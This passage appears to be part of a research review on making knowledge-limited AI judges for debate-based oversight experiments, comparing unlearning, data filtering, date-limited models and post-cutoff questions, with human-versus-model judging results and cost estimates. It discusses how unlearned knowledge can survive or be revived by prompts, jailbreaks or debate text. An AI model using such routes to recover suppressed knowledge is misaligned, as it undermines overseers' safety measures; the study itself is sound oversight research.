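*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) reports a case in which prompting did not restore the forgotten knowledge. Unlearning by gradient ascent had cut the language model Yi-6B's score on the forgotten material from 78.90 to 0.00. Adding five demonstrations to the prompt raised the score only to 0.01, and jailbreaks also failed. But gradient ascent can reduce a model's answers to gibberish, so the zero score may mean that the model was too damaged to use a prompt at all. Whether prompts can restore knowledge probably depends on the unlearning method, and nobody appears to have tested this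 with debate transcripts.

### Losing the ability to read about the subject

RMU is especially likely to leave a judge unable to follow a debate, because it disrupts the judge's hidden states on any text that resembles the forget set, including what the debaters write. In a debate about vitamins, this could affect nearly every sentence.

Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2025) measured this damage in *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*. They trained two models, Gemma-2B-IT and Qwen3-8B, on the fictional authors from *TOFU*, then used six methods to make them forget 5% of those authors. They asked each model about the forgotten authors with and without a passage that gave the answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded the answers, and its grades matched a person's on 97.5% of a sample of 120.

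The table covers the three methods that best combined forgetting with keeping general ability. One of them, UNDIAL, trains the model towards altered answers instead of penalising the right ones. The last two columns show the results after Peng and colleagues added a repair to the training.

| Model and method | Right without passage | Right with passage | Repaired, without passage | Repaired, with passage |
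|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, RMU | 0% | 0% | 1% | 99% |
| Gemma, NPO | 19% | 81% | 25% | 98% |
| Gemma, UNDIAL | 39% | 82% | 38% | 98% |
| Qwen3, RMU | 0% | 5% | 1% | 97% |
| Qwen3, NPO | 14% | 84% | 20% | 95% |
| Qwen3, UNDIAL | 38% | 97% | 39% | 98% |

Before unlearning, both models answered about 97% of the questions correctly when given the passage, judging by the drops that Peng and colleagues report. RMU removed almost all of that ability, and on Gemma it did so whether the forget set held 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. In another experiment, Gemma had to forget sales contracts between particular companies. After RMU, it answered either none or a quarter of the questions correctly when given the passage, depending on which contracts it had forgotten.

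NPO did less harm to reading than RMU, but some of its errors would be harder to notice. When the passage stated that an author grew up in Karachi, the RMU version of Gemma repeated a meaningless fragment, while the NPO version answered fluently that she grew up in Tokyo. Peng and colleagues argue that NPO's penalty on the right answer still applies when the prompt contains that answer. A judge trained with NPO might therefore write a plausible verdict based on something neither debater had claimed.

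UNDIAL preserved reading comprehension best on Qwen3, but both UNDIAL models still answered more than a third of the questions without the passage. A model trained without data on those authors would answer fewer, so both models had kept some of the knowledge.

*TOFU* is a narrow test with short passages, but O'Brien and colleagues found a similar problem with real biology. After they added circuit breaking, which also disrupts hidden states, their filtered models could no longer reliably answer questions even when the abstract gave the answer. An experimenter could easily mistake this fault for evidence that debate does not help ignorant judges.

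### A repair that may bring back too much

Peng and colleagues' repair adds a term to the loss that unlearning minimises:

L = L_unlearning + λ × average of KL(p_new(· | q, c) ‖ p_old(· | q, c)).

In this formula, q is a question about the forgotten material, c is a passage containing the answer, and p_new and p_old are the probabilities that the unlearned and original models give to possible answers. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they match. λ sets the weight of the repair. When the passage is present, the model learns to respond as the original did, while the rest of the loss still trains it not to answer from memory.

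With short, clear passages the repair worked almost perfectly, though NPO models became about 6 points better at answering without the passage. Peng and colleagues also used GPT-4o mini to put the answer in a longer paragraph with irrelevant or made-up details, which is somewhat closer to a debate. On these paragraphs, the repaired Gemma models got 60.5% right with RMU, 85% with NPO and 86.5% with UNDIAL.

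The repair could leave a judge with hidden knowledge, because the original model knew the answers and every passage in the repair training was true. A model could satisfy the new term by learning to use whatever passage it is given, as an ignorant reader would, but it could also do so by learning to recognise the true answer when it appears.

Another test by Peng and colleagues gives some reason to worry. They put the true statement in the prompt together with one or more false statements that contradicted it. The figures below are for repaired versions of Gemma, and the last column shows the expected score from picking one statement at random.

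| False statements in the prompt | RMU | NPO | UNDIAL | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 65% | 84.5% | 50% |
| 3 | 45% | 60.5% | 86% | 25% |
| 5 | 34.5% | 62% | 81.5% | 17% |

Peng and colleagues count high scores here as a success, because the models picked out the correct information despite the distractions. The same scores would be suspicious in a judge meant to lack this knowledge. The statements are about invented authors, so a reader who had never heard of them would have little basis for preferring the true statement, and the models may have recognised it from training.

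The advantage may also have arisen because the true statement fitted the question better or came in a more favourable position. The style of *TOFU*'s answers makes some of them guessable even by a model that never saw them. Peng and colleagues did not run this test on a reference model that was never taught the material, which would show how much of the advantage came from such clues.

### Deleting the decisive fact

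An experimenter could distinguish learning, revival and failure to read by giving the altered judge and a never-taught reference judge two versions of each debate. One is complete, and the other omits every mention of the fact that should settle the question. In the pellagra debate, the second version would omit lime's effects on niacin and thiamine, including any reply that reveals them. The debaters still name their answers and make their other arguments, and a neutral sentence of similar length fills each gap so that neither side seems to have less to say. The experimenter should choose the decisive facts before seeing any verdicts.

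A judge that relies on the transcript should do much worse without the decisive fact. A judge whose knowledge has revived will still pick niacin, because the name and the surrounding discussion are enough to trigger that knowledge. A judge that cannot understand text about the subject will do badly with or without the fact.

Suppose that the reference judge gets 55% of verdicts right without the decisive fact and 80% with it. Suppose also that any discussion of the subject revives a third of the answers in the two judges with revived knowledge.

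| Judge | Question alone | Debate without the decisive fact | Complete debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never-taught reference | 50% | 55% | 80% |
| Learns from the text | 50% | 54% | 79% |
| Revives a third of the answers, reads normally | 50% | 70% | 87% |
| Revives a third of the answers, reads poorly | 50% | 70% | 80% |
| Cannot read about the subject | 50% | 50% | 51% |

The judge in the third row gets the revived third right in both versions and does as well as the reference on the rest. Without the decisive fact, its accuracy is

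1/3 + 2/3 × 55% = 70%,

and the same calculation with 80% gives 87% for the complete debate.

The judge in the fourth row is the most misleading. It scores 80% on complete debates, the same as the reference, because its revived knowledge makes up for its poor reading. An experimenter who used only complete debates would accept it as a good substitute for an ignorant reader. The shortened debates reveal the problem, because the judge scores 15 points more than the reference when the decisive fact is missing. With 400 questions, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 7 points.

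The shortened debates would not reveal knowledge that the judge recovers only after reading the decisive fact. Such a judge would match the reference on debates without the fact and beat it on the complete debate. Another version, in which the debaters claim the reverse of the decisive fact, would help confirm this. If they agreed that lime destroys niacin and frees thiamine, the reference should move towards thiamine, while a judge that had recovered the real answer would tend to stay with niacin. This version would also test whether Peng and colleagues' repair produces a judge that follows the text or one that recognises the truth.

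Experimenters could try a small version of this control with the models that O'Brien and colleagues released. They would apply unlearning to the unfiltered model and use the strongly filtered one as the reference. The reference would be imperfect because the filtered model still contains some of the biology knowledge. The debates would also have to be short.

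## Does an ignorant model judge like a layperson?

A model that lacks the facts about vitamins, but can learn them from a transcript, may still not judge like a person who has never studied nutrition. That person also has scraps of knowledge, mistaken beliefs and some sense of what they don't know. Unlearning and data exclusion only remove knowledge, so they supply none of these. In two studies, people and language models judged the same kinds of debate, which comes close to measuring the difference. But the models had learned the subjects, so the studies are only weak evidence of how an ignorant model would behave.

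### What a layperson knows

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people two-choice questions on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Before getting any help, the participants answered 55% correctly, which by the earlier formula means they knew about 10% of the answers. They scored 60% on the questions where they felt surer than a guess, so their confidence was related to what they knew, but only weakly.

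Even a weak sense of this kind can help a person work with an AI system. Recchia and colleagues re-examined the conversations from Bowman and colleagues' sandwiching experiment and found that, on the exam questions, people who had more than one exchange with the assistant were less likely to answer correctly. They suspect that some participants gave their own answer when they knew it and accepted the assistant's when they didn't. This strategy can be more accurate than either the person or the assistant alone, even though the person doesn't check the assistant's reasoning. A judge with no knowledge of the subject can't use it, because it has no answers of its own.

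The table compares a layperson with the three kinds of knowledge-limited judge, using nutrition as the subject.

| Judge | What it knows | What it tends to get wrong | Sense of its own ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layperson | Scraps, such as that oranges contain vitamin C | Popular misconceptions | Weak but real |
| Unlearned model | Whatever the unlearning missed or only suppressed | It may lean against the truth or invent a fluent answer | Apparently untested |
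| Filtered model | What it picked up from text that the filter missed | It may confuse basic categories, like the model that called bone cysts bacteria | Apparently untested |
| Date-limited model | What people had published by the cutoff | Beliefs that later research overturned | Poor, if it cannot work out its own cutoff |

### People and models judging the same debates

Carro and colleagues chose ten scientific and technical topics that most people know little about, such as nuclear fusion, mirror-image molecules and supersonic aircraft. For each topic they wrote a true and a false general statement, then ten pairs of specific ones. The false general statement about aircraft was that nobody had built one that could reliably fly faster than sound. In one specific pair, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one was that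 it funded exploratory research and then lost interest. Someone who believes the false general statement will probably prefer the false specific one.

Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated, each arguing for one of the two specific statements. Each debater had three turns of at most 100 words and had to keep its arguments consistent with the general statement on its side.

The 507 human judges took part in five experiments, one with consultancy and four with debate. They first said which general statement they believed, and the team kept the numbers on each side roughly equal. In the main debate experiment, which had 92 judges, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, with 19 judges switching from the wrong answer to the right one and four switching the other way. Accuracy rose from 20% to 44% among judges who believed the general falsehood, and from 62% to 70% among the others. Among the 80 judges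 in the consultancy experiment, accuracy went from 51% to 49%, yet average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

The 16-point gain probably overstates the effect of debate, because those 92 people had an unusually low starting score. In two of the other experiments, people also judged a debate before discussing it with other judges. Across all three groups, which total 324 people, accuracy rose from 48% to 59%. That gain is smaller, but it would very rarely occur by chance.

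The next table gives the results for model judges that were not told what to believe. The last two columns, calculated from the published figures, show how often a judge corrected an initially wrong answer and how often it abandoned an initially right one.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (main experiment) | 41.3% | 57.6% | 35% | 11% |
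| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | 43% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 30% | 6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 43% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 63% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | 18% | 10% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4% | 62.8% | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2% | 58.6% | – | – |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | – | – |

Among the models, only GPT-5.2's rise and Gemma's fall were statistically significant. Claude Sonnet 4's fall came close.

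### Do the starting points explain the difference?

The five commercial models started with such high accuracy that none could have matched the human gain of 16 points, even with perfect verdicts. GPT-5.2 gained 5.6 of a possible 15 points, or 37%, while the people in the main experiment gained 28% of what was possible for them. By this measure, GPT-5.2 benefited from debate at least as much as they did.

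A high starting score also leaves a judge with more right answers to lose. If *a* is the starting accuracy, *c* the share of wrong answers the judge corrects and *l* the share of right answers it loses, then

change in accuracy = (1 − *a*) × *c* − *a* × *l*.

If a judge started at 85% accuracy and changed its mind at the same rates as the people did (*c* = 0.35 and *l* = 0.105), its accuracy would fall by nearly 4 points. Claude Sonnet 4's 6-point fall is therefore weaker evidence of bad judging than it looks.

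The comparison still somewhat favors Claude, because many of the people's right answers were lucky guesses, which are easier to give up than answers one knows. Claude's starting score implies that it knew about 70% of the answers, so it should have given up right answers less often than the people did, but it gave them up about as often. It corrected wrong answers only half as often, though it had just 28 to correct.

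Prior knowledge explains even less about the three small models, which had plenty of room to improve but all got worse. One cause was the order of the arguments. Llama was right 83% of the time when the debater defending the truth came first and 42% when that debater came second. For Gemma, the figures were 68% and 27%. Removing knowledge from these judges would not fix this, and it would not help Elasky and colleagues' judges that failed to check arguments either.

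Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less when it has to overturn a belief. They also suggest that Claude Sonnet 4 may be too close to the debaters in ability, and the small models too far below them. Their experiment cannot separate these explanations, because no judge lacked the facts while keeping its ability. The answer key is also somewhat uncertain, because the team wrote the statements without having experts check them. A well-informed judge might dispute one statement marked true, that 3D printing has enabled the fabrication of human organs.

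### Telling a model what to believe

The team also gave model judges beliefs to try to put them in the same position as people. The simplest method was to state a general belief in the model's standing instructions. The belief was true in half of the runs and false in the other half. Across all runs, the commercial models then started at 50% to 54%.

These averages resemble those of an ignorant judge because they combine high scores with the true belief and low scores with the false one. Claude Sonnet 4 started at 91% with the true belief and 13% with the false one. After a debate it scored 93% and 8%, so each belief had become slightly stronger. GPT-5.2 moved further in the same directions, from 86% to 99% and from 17% to 6%. Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 97% to 100% with the true belief and from 4% to 20% with the false one. Its average gain of 10 points was the largest of any model.

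Most of these gains are also smaller than the human gain, even though the models now started near 50%. Prior knowledge could still explain the difference, because the true facts were still in the models' weights. Each judge had instructions to rely only on its assigned belief and the arguments, but could change its mind if the reasons were strong enough. A judge may therefore have stayed wrong because it was following instructions, or changed its mind because it drew on the facts in its weights.

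For the three small models, the team also tried adding a demographic description and changing the hidden states directly. This second method, persona capping, has four steps:

1. Write descriptions of 20 characters. Ten are likely to hold the true beliefs, such as a physicist, and ten the false ones, such as someone afraid of flying.
2. Have the model answer 50 science questions as each character, using three versions of the description.
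3. Average the hidden states from those answers and subtract the average for the model's usual answers. Scaled to length 1, the result is a direction *v* for that character.
4. While the model judges, measure how far its hidden state *h* lies along *v*. If the distance *h*·*v* is below a threshold τ, replace *h* with *h* + (τ − *h*·*v*)*v*, which moves it up to the threshold.

The models' specific answers matched the intended belief only 58% of the time with capping alone, compared with 76% with the written instruction alone and 79% with all three methods together. Capping also made Gemma worse at questions it had previously answered correctly. Debate did not significantly improve any of the small models, whichever method the team used.

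Even a model that accepts a false belief may not hold it as a person would. People's specific answers agreed with their general belief 67% of the time, compared with 87% for models given a belief in their instructions. For example, someone who thinks supersonic aircraft never existed may still half remember Concorde, while a model told the same falsehood applies it more consistently.

### Beliefs that people already hold

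In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied COVID-19, a subject on which people had firm opinions. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views and 34 sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks did not work. The participants judged specific claims, such as whether homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant. It could cite both reliable and unreliable sources, and the participants could question it.

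| Judges | Debate: before, after | Consultancy: before, after | Debate's final lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2%, 71.1% | 63.4%, 55.9% | 15.2 points |
| Sceptical | 62.0%, 69.0% | 59.3%, 64.3% | 4.7 points |

Debate improved accuracy by about 7 points for both mainstream and sceptical judges. Prior beliefs do seem to have mattered in consultancy. When a consultant argued against a correct answer, mainstream judges abandoned it 60% of the time and sceptics 39%, perhaps because sceptics were less inclined to trust an adviser. However, the evidence for a real difference between the groups is weak, because a statistical test of whether belief changed debate's advantage was inconclusive.

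Debate's measured lead over consultancy may also be overstated, because practice and selection could both have raised the debate scores. The consultancies came first, and the researchers then chose 51 of the participants for the debates, partly for how thoughtfully they had engaged.

In a second experiment, GPT-4o also served as a judge. Some versions were given a participant's age, education, politics and opinions about COVID-19, and told to judge as that person. After a debate, these persona judges were right 78.5% of the time if the debaters also knew the persona, and 77.3% if they did not. People were right 70.1% of the time, and GPT-4o without a persona 69.8%. The personas therefore moved the model's accuracy further from that of the people it was imitating. Rahman and colleagues do not report accuracy separately for the sceptical personas, so it is unclear whether those did worse.

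Judging by accuracy alone, plain GPT-4o looks like an excellent substitute for a person. Yet it gave the same verdict as the human judge in only 67.9% of debates. Two judges with those accuracies whose mistakes had nothing to do with each other would agree

0.701 × 0.698 + 0.299 × 0.302 = 58%

of the time. Much of the agreement comes simply from both judges being right fairly often. With personas, agreement in debates was 66.1%, when unrelated mistakes would give about 61%. Personas did bring the model closer to people in consultancy, where agreement rose from 52.2% to 64.7%.

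### What removing facts leaves out

A judge whose relevant knowledge had been perfectly removed would neither know the answers nor lean towards wrong ones, so it would start at about 50% accuracy. The people in Carro's main experiment started at 41.3%, which implies that the share of questions they reliably got wrong was 17 points larger than the share they knew. Debate had to correct their mistakes as well as fill gaps in their knowledge. An experiment using a judge with no initial opinion would test only how well debate fills gaps.

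Adding the misconceptions afterwards may be difficult. When O'Brien and colleagues trained filtered models on false biology, the models' scores on the real questions often rose. Nobody appears to have tried a written instruction on a filtered judge, but it might work better than it did on Claude or GPT-5.2, because the judge's weights would contain little to contradict it.

Date-limited models have misconceptions from their own period, which can differ from those of laypeople today. In the early twentieth century, many doctors thought that pellagra was an infection or that spoiled maize caused it. A judge trained on old text, such as talkie, might have picked up either idea. Few people today would start from the spoiled-maize theory, but the judge could use it to conclude that the Mexican villagers stayed well because lime made bad maize safe to eat, an explanation that favours neither niacin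 nor thiamine.

Model judges also differ from people in how they express confidence. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, people's verdicts after a debate were right 74% of the time when their confidence was at least 75, compared with 61% overall. Model judges with a false belief were more confident when they were wrong than when they were right. Claude's confidence also fell after consultancy, while people's rose sharply. Models presumably learn how to express confidence from their training as a whole, so removing their knowledge of one subject is unlikely to make them express it as people do.

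The same is probably true of how easily a judge accepts what it reads. Recchia and colleagues told their participants that the language model was usually right. After talking to it, people multiplied the odds they gave its preferred answer by about five, or by only about three if they had first read its arguments for both answers. How far an unlearned judge would defer depends on its training and its prompt, and there is no obvious reason for it to match either figure. People also get bored, which is why Carro's team kept each turn to 100 words. Tests with a model judge would not show whether a longer debate would bore people.

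Laypeople also differ from one another, so their mistakes can partly cancel out. The majority vote of groups of three people rose in accuracy from 43% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Panels of seven copies of Claude were not significantly more accurate than panels of three. An experiment that runs one unlearned judge a thousand times still has a sample of one judge.

### Matching only what the experiment varies

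An experimenter could reply that a judge does not need to resemble people in every way. Comparing two judges that differ only in the facts they lack is enough to measure how much those facts matter, and misconceptions and boredom would make the result harder to interpret. The reply also works for some comparisons between protocols. If misconceptions lower people's scores by five points in both debate and consultancy, a judge without misconceptions will still show the right difference between the two.

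The reply fails when the missing trait affects one protocol more than the other. In the COVID-19 study, debate's lead over consultancy was three times as large among mainstream judges as among sceptics. If that difference is real, a judge with neither set of beliefs would give a single figure for debate's lead, which might fit neither group. The problem was clearer with Claude, which lost 17 points in consultancy and gained 2 in debate with a true belief, but gained 10 in consultancy and lost 5 in debate with a false one.

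Experimenters can test the reply by giving people some of the same debates and consultancies. They should compare how often people and the model correct wrong answers and abandon right ones, because similar average accuracy can come from very different verdicts. If people and the model are both more accurate under the same protocol, by a similar margin, the model is a reasonable stand-in for people when trying out variations of that protocol. Reliably detecting a ten-point difference between protocols takes nearly 400 independent human verdicts on each. Carro's main comparison had 92 for debate and 80 for consultancy.

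## What does each method cost, and which experiment does it suit?

Human verdicts are slow to collect but fairly cheap. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 400 people each read one AI debate about a detective story and name the culprit. They paid $4.50 for an expected 15 minutes, plus $0.50 for a right answer, and excluded 31 people who had failed a check on the story or read implausibly fast. A usable verdict therefore cost about $5, before any recruitment platform fees. An experiment with 400 verdicts on debate and 400 on consultancy would cost about $4,000. An expensive model judge is worth building only if it replaces many such experiments.

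### What pretraining costs

A standard estimate of the computation needed to train a language model is

operations ≈ 6 × weights × tokens.

Reading one token takes about two operations per weight, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. For talkie, the model trained on pre-1931 text, and for one of O'Brien and colleagues' biology-filtered models, this gives:

- talkie: 6 × 13 billion × 260 billion ≈ 2.0 × 10²² operations
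- filtered model: 6 × 6.86 billion × 550 billion ≈ 2.3 × 10²² operations

O'Brien and colleagues measured 3.1 × 10²² operations for training each of their models. This is more than the estimate, mainly because their software saved memory by recalculating intermediate results instead of storing them. Each of their Nvidia H100 chips performed 558 trillion operations per second, so training one model took about 15,600 chip-hours, or five days on 128 chips. At the same efficiency, training talkie would take about 14,000 chip-hours.

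Renting an H100 cost close to $3 an hour in August 2026, up from just under $2 in January, according to figures from the price tracker Silicon Data in World Journal's *算力仍缺、Nvidia舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升* (2026). At $3 an hour, the filtered model would cost about $47,000 and talkie about $42,000. Talkie's modern twin used the same computation, so the pair would cost about $84,000.

These estimates will quickly go out of date. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, listed H100 prices between $2.00 and $2.82 for March. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports a 35% rise since January, citing the data firm Ornn.

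The estimates also leave out salaries, failed runs and the preparation of the text. O'Brien and colleagues did all their pretraining under a compute contract worth $476,000, about ten times the estimate for one model. Their filtering run used 80 H100s for a day and a half, which would cost about $8,600 at the August price. The run took 18% of the chip-hours needed to train a model, although filtering accounts for less than 1% of the arithmetic. Part of the filtering is a word search that runs on ordinary processors, so the H100s may have been idle for much of the time.

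Labelling doesn't have to take much work. Rathi and Radford had Claude Sonnet 4 label whole documents or sentences as medical or not, then used these coarse labels to train a classifier that labels individual tokens. This classifier filtered only slightly worse than one trained on token-level labels.

The larger problem is that a model trained for $47,000 would be a weak judge. Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B, a much better model of similar size, on about 15 trillion tokens. Training a filtered model on that much text would take about 7 × 10²³ operations and cost about $1.5 million at the same efficiency and price.

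### What the other methods cost

Unlearning is thousands of times cheaper. Kaleem ran the GPT-2 experiments on an ordinary processor and the Qwen3 ones on a single T4, a chip far slower than an H100. For a judge with 8 billion weights, suppose the run takes 1,500 steps, the most Kaleem allowed, with 16,000 tokens in each. Processing those 24 million tokens would take about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ operations, or less than an hour on one H100, and cost under $3. Small runs often use a chip inefficiently, so the real cost could be several times higher.

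Unlearning will probably take many attempts. Kaleem accepted an unlearned model only if it answered at most 15% of the forgotten questions, kept at least 80% of its accuracy on retained facts, and had a perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text) no more than 20% above the original's. RMU met these conditions on Qwen3 only after the limit rose from 600 steps to 1,500. By this estimate, fifty attempts on an 8-billion-weight judge would cost about $150, so most of the expense is the researcher's time checking the results.

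Distilling the unlearned model into a new one takes nearly as much compute as pretraining. Lee and colleagues put it at 60% to 80% of the compute of retraining, but they count only training steps. The teacher also has to process the text in each distillation step, which adds about two operations per weight to the usual six. Unless the experimenter can store and reuse the teacher's outputs, this raises the range to about 80% to 107%, and the main saving is in labelling. Distillation makes most sense for a developer who is already distilling a large model into a smaller one, because unlearning the subject beforehand adds very little compute.

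Asking about events after a model's cutoff requires no training, but somebody has to write the questions. The expert-written WMDP questions cost about $48 each, so 200 questions at that rate would cost nearly $10,000. Questions about the news need less expertise, though someone still has to establish when each answer first became public.

The table puts the methods side by side. Its prices cover computing only, except in the last row.

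| Method | Cost | Data work | Access needed | Most capable judge available | How complete the ignorance is | Useful life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning | Under $3 per attempt for 8 billion weights | A forget set and a retain set | The weights | Any open-weights model the experimenter can afford to train | Often superficial; newer methods leave less | One model and one subject |
| Unlearning, then distillation | About $35,000–50,000 for 7 billion weights, if the ratio for small models holds | A small labelled sample and a large body of general text | The weights and pretraining text | Tested only up to 2 billion weights | Close to never-taught in very small models | One subject |
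| Subject filtering | About $47,000, or nothing for a released model | A filter for the entire pretraining set | Control of pretraining | gpt-oss-120B, with an undocumented filter; otherwise 6.9 billion weights | Near chance once the questions offer no shortcuts | One subject, until the model is too weak for the debaters |
| Date-limited pretraining | About $42,000 for talkie, or nothing for a released model | Finding, dating and transcribing old text | Control of pretraining | talkie, with 13 billion weights | Whole fields missing, with a few leaks | Any later discovery, until the model is too weak for the debaters |
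| Post-cutoff questions | Up to $10,000 per 200 questions | Writing questions and checking dates | Text in, text out | The best closed models | Complete for the event, but the surrounding expertise remains | Until a judge has a later cutoff |

### Costs that recur

With data exclusion, the developer has to filter the text and train a new model for each subject, so ten subjects would cost about $470,000. A judge trained without nutrition science, for example, is unsuitable for a debate about contract law if its training data included law books. Anthropic's removable modules might avoid the repeated training by covering several subjects in one run, but nobody has tested those models as judges.

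Making the knowledgeable twin may cost less than a second full training run. Rathi and Radford found that filtering has most of its effect early in training, so they expect that a developer could add the missing text back later at reasonable cost. An experimenter could have the filtered model judge a set of debates, teach it the subject, and then have it judge the same debates again.

With post-cutoff questions, the judge costs nothing to make, but someone has to write a new set of questions whenever a judge with a later cutoff replaces the old one. At $10,000 a set, five new sets would cost more than pretraining a filtered model. New questions also make it hard to compare results across years, because an improvement may come from a better judge or from easier questions. Giving the new questions to the old judge as well would separate the two, if the developer still offers that judge.

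Unlearning has to be repeated for each subject and each new model. The training is cheap, but it gives only weak assurance that the judge lacks the knowledge, and every new judge needs the full set of checks.

### Why closed models leave only the dates

The most capable models are mostly closed, so outsiders can send them text and read the replies but can't obtain the weights. Unlearning changes the weights, and RMU also needs the hidden states. Filtering and date-limited pretraining have to happen before the model exists. Some developers let customers fine-tune a closed model, but usually only on examples of the answers they want. Customers could train the model to answer wrongly or to decline, but this would at best suppress its knowledge. The remaining option is to choose questions the model cannot have read about.

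Closed access also rules out most ways of checking that the judge lacks the knowledge. The experimenter can't use probes or the logit lens, and may not be able to see the probabilities the judge assigns to the two answers.

Rathi and Radford suggest that developers give the public a filtered model and trusted users the complete one. Researchers with access to both would then have a matched pair of judges far more capable than any that exist now.

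### Matching the method to the experiment

Unlearning is the practical choice for trying out many debate protocols on an established subject, because the judge has to reason well and the experimenter may have to change subjects. The released biology models are better for measuring what knowledge itself contributes, despite their weakness, because the filtered and unfiltered versions had nearly the same training. A historical model suits questions about discoveries made after its cutoff, particularly if the experimenter wants to keep using the same questions for years. Post-cutoff questions suit studies of how a judge handles new claims in a field it already understands.

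Someone who needs only one comparison between debate and consultancy should probably use human judges, because a new filtered judge would save money only after replacing about a dozen such comparisons.

### A worked example: 200 medical questions

Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether debate helps a judge with no medical training. The experimenter has 200 exam questions, each cut down to the right answer and the most tempting wrong one. One question is whether pellagra comes from a lack of niacin or thiamine.

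Rathi and Radford's filtered models have very little medical knowledge, but with at most 1.8 billion weights they are too incoherent to serve as judges. Talkie would suit only the questions whose answers date from after 1930. A closed model would have too much knowledge. GPT-5.2, for example, would get about 170 of the 200 questions right before any debate if it matched its starting accuracy in Carro and colleagues' experiment.

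The best remaining candidate is Llama 3.3 70B with its medical knowledge unlearned. The original model judged the debates about invented continents very well. Each unlearning attempt would cost about $20. Xiao and colleagues' combination of MLP breaking with CIR and MCU is the obvious method to try first, but its published results are for a smaller model, with 8 billion weights.

The experimenter can first test unlearning on a small scale. Training a model with 1.8 billion weights on 20 tokens per weight, a common rule for using compute efficiently, would cost about $800. The experimenter would train one such model on all the data and another on the same data without medical text, unlearn medicine from the first, and compare the two. The filtered model is too weak to judge, but it can serve as an example of a model that was never taught medicine, against which to check the unlearned one.

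Next comes the test of naive accuracy. For a judge that guesses on 200 questions, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.07,

or about 7 percentage points. The experimenter should discard a judge that gets 114 or more right, because it has probably kept some medical knowledge, and one that gets 86 or fewer right, because it probably leans against the truth. If laypeople who take the same test average 55% instead of 50%, both limits should move up by five points. Ten people's answers to every question would cost about $300 at the hourly rate that Liu and colleagues paid, assuming 30 seconds per answer.

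Passing this test is only weak evidence. By the earlier formula, a judge that knows 20% of the answers should get about 120 right, but about one time in six it would score below 114 by chance and pass. An experimenter who tried five such judges on the same questions would have a better than even chance of passing at least one, if their guesses were unrelated. The experimenter should therefore use other questions during repeated attempts at unlearning and keep these 200 for a single final test. Using a thousand other exam questions would also reduce the margin to about 3 points.

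In the main experiment, the judge sees each question with a debate and, separately, with a consultancy in which the consultant defends the wrong answer half the time. Because the same judge sees every question under both protocols, 200 questions give more statistical power than they would with separate groups of people. If the two verdicts differ on 30% of the questions, the experiment would have about a 75% chance of detecting a ten-point advantage for debate.

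It also needs these controls:

- The original model judges the same debates, to show what difference medical knowledge makes.
- Another copy judges them after the same method has removed an unrelated subject, such as contract law. If it also does worse than the original, the procedure has probably damaged the model's reasoning.
- The unlearned judge answers everyday health questions that most laypeople can answer, to check that it has kept common knowledge.
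- The judge and 200 people read debates with the decisive fact deleted. The people stand in for the missing never-taught reference, at a cost of about $1,000.
- The debaters write equally long speeches and explain their technical terms.

The last of these matters because presentation can change verdicts by more than the margin of error. Liu and colleagues rewrote one side of their debates to add jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or an early claim meant to anchor the reader. With all four techniques pooled, people's verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side, whether or not it was right. The study was too small to establish the effect of any one technique. It probably also overstates the effect of ordinary jargon, because the team kept only rewritten debates that had changed the verdict of at least one model judge.

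The rehearsal, the human answers and fifty attempts at unlearning would together cost about $4,000. Comparing the two protocols once with people would cost about the same, so using this judge saves money from the second comparison onward.

A judge can pass the first test and still fail later. Suppose it gets 104 questions right before any debate, which looks like guessing. When it reads the debates without the decisive fact, it gets 146 right, while the people get 112. The gap is 17 points, and chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 10. The debates may have restored the judge's medical knowledge, or the judge may be much better than people at drawing conclusions from incomplete arguments. In either case, the experimenter should discard the judge because it does not judge as someone without medical training would.
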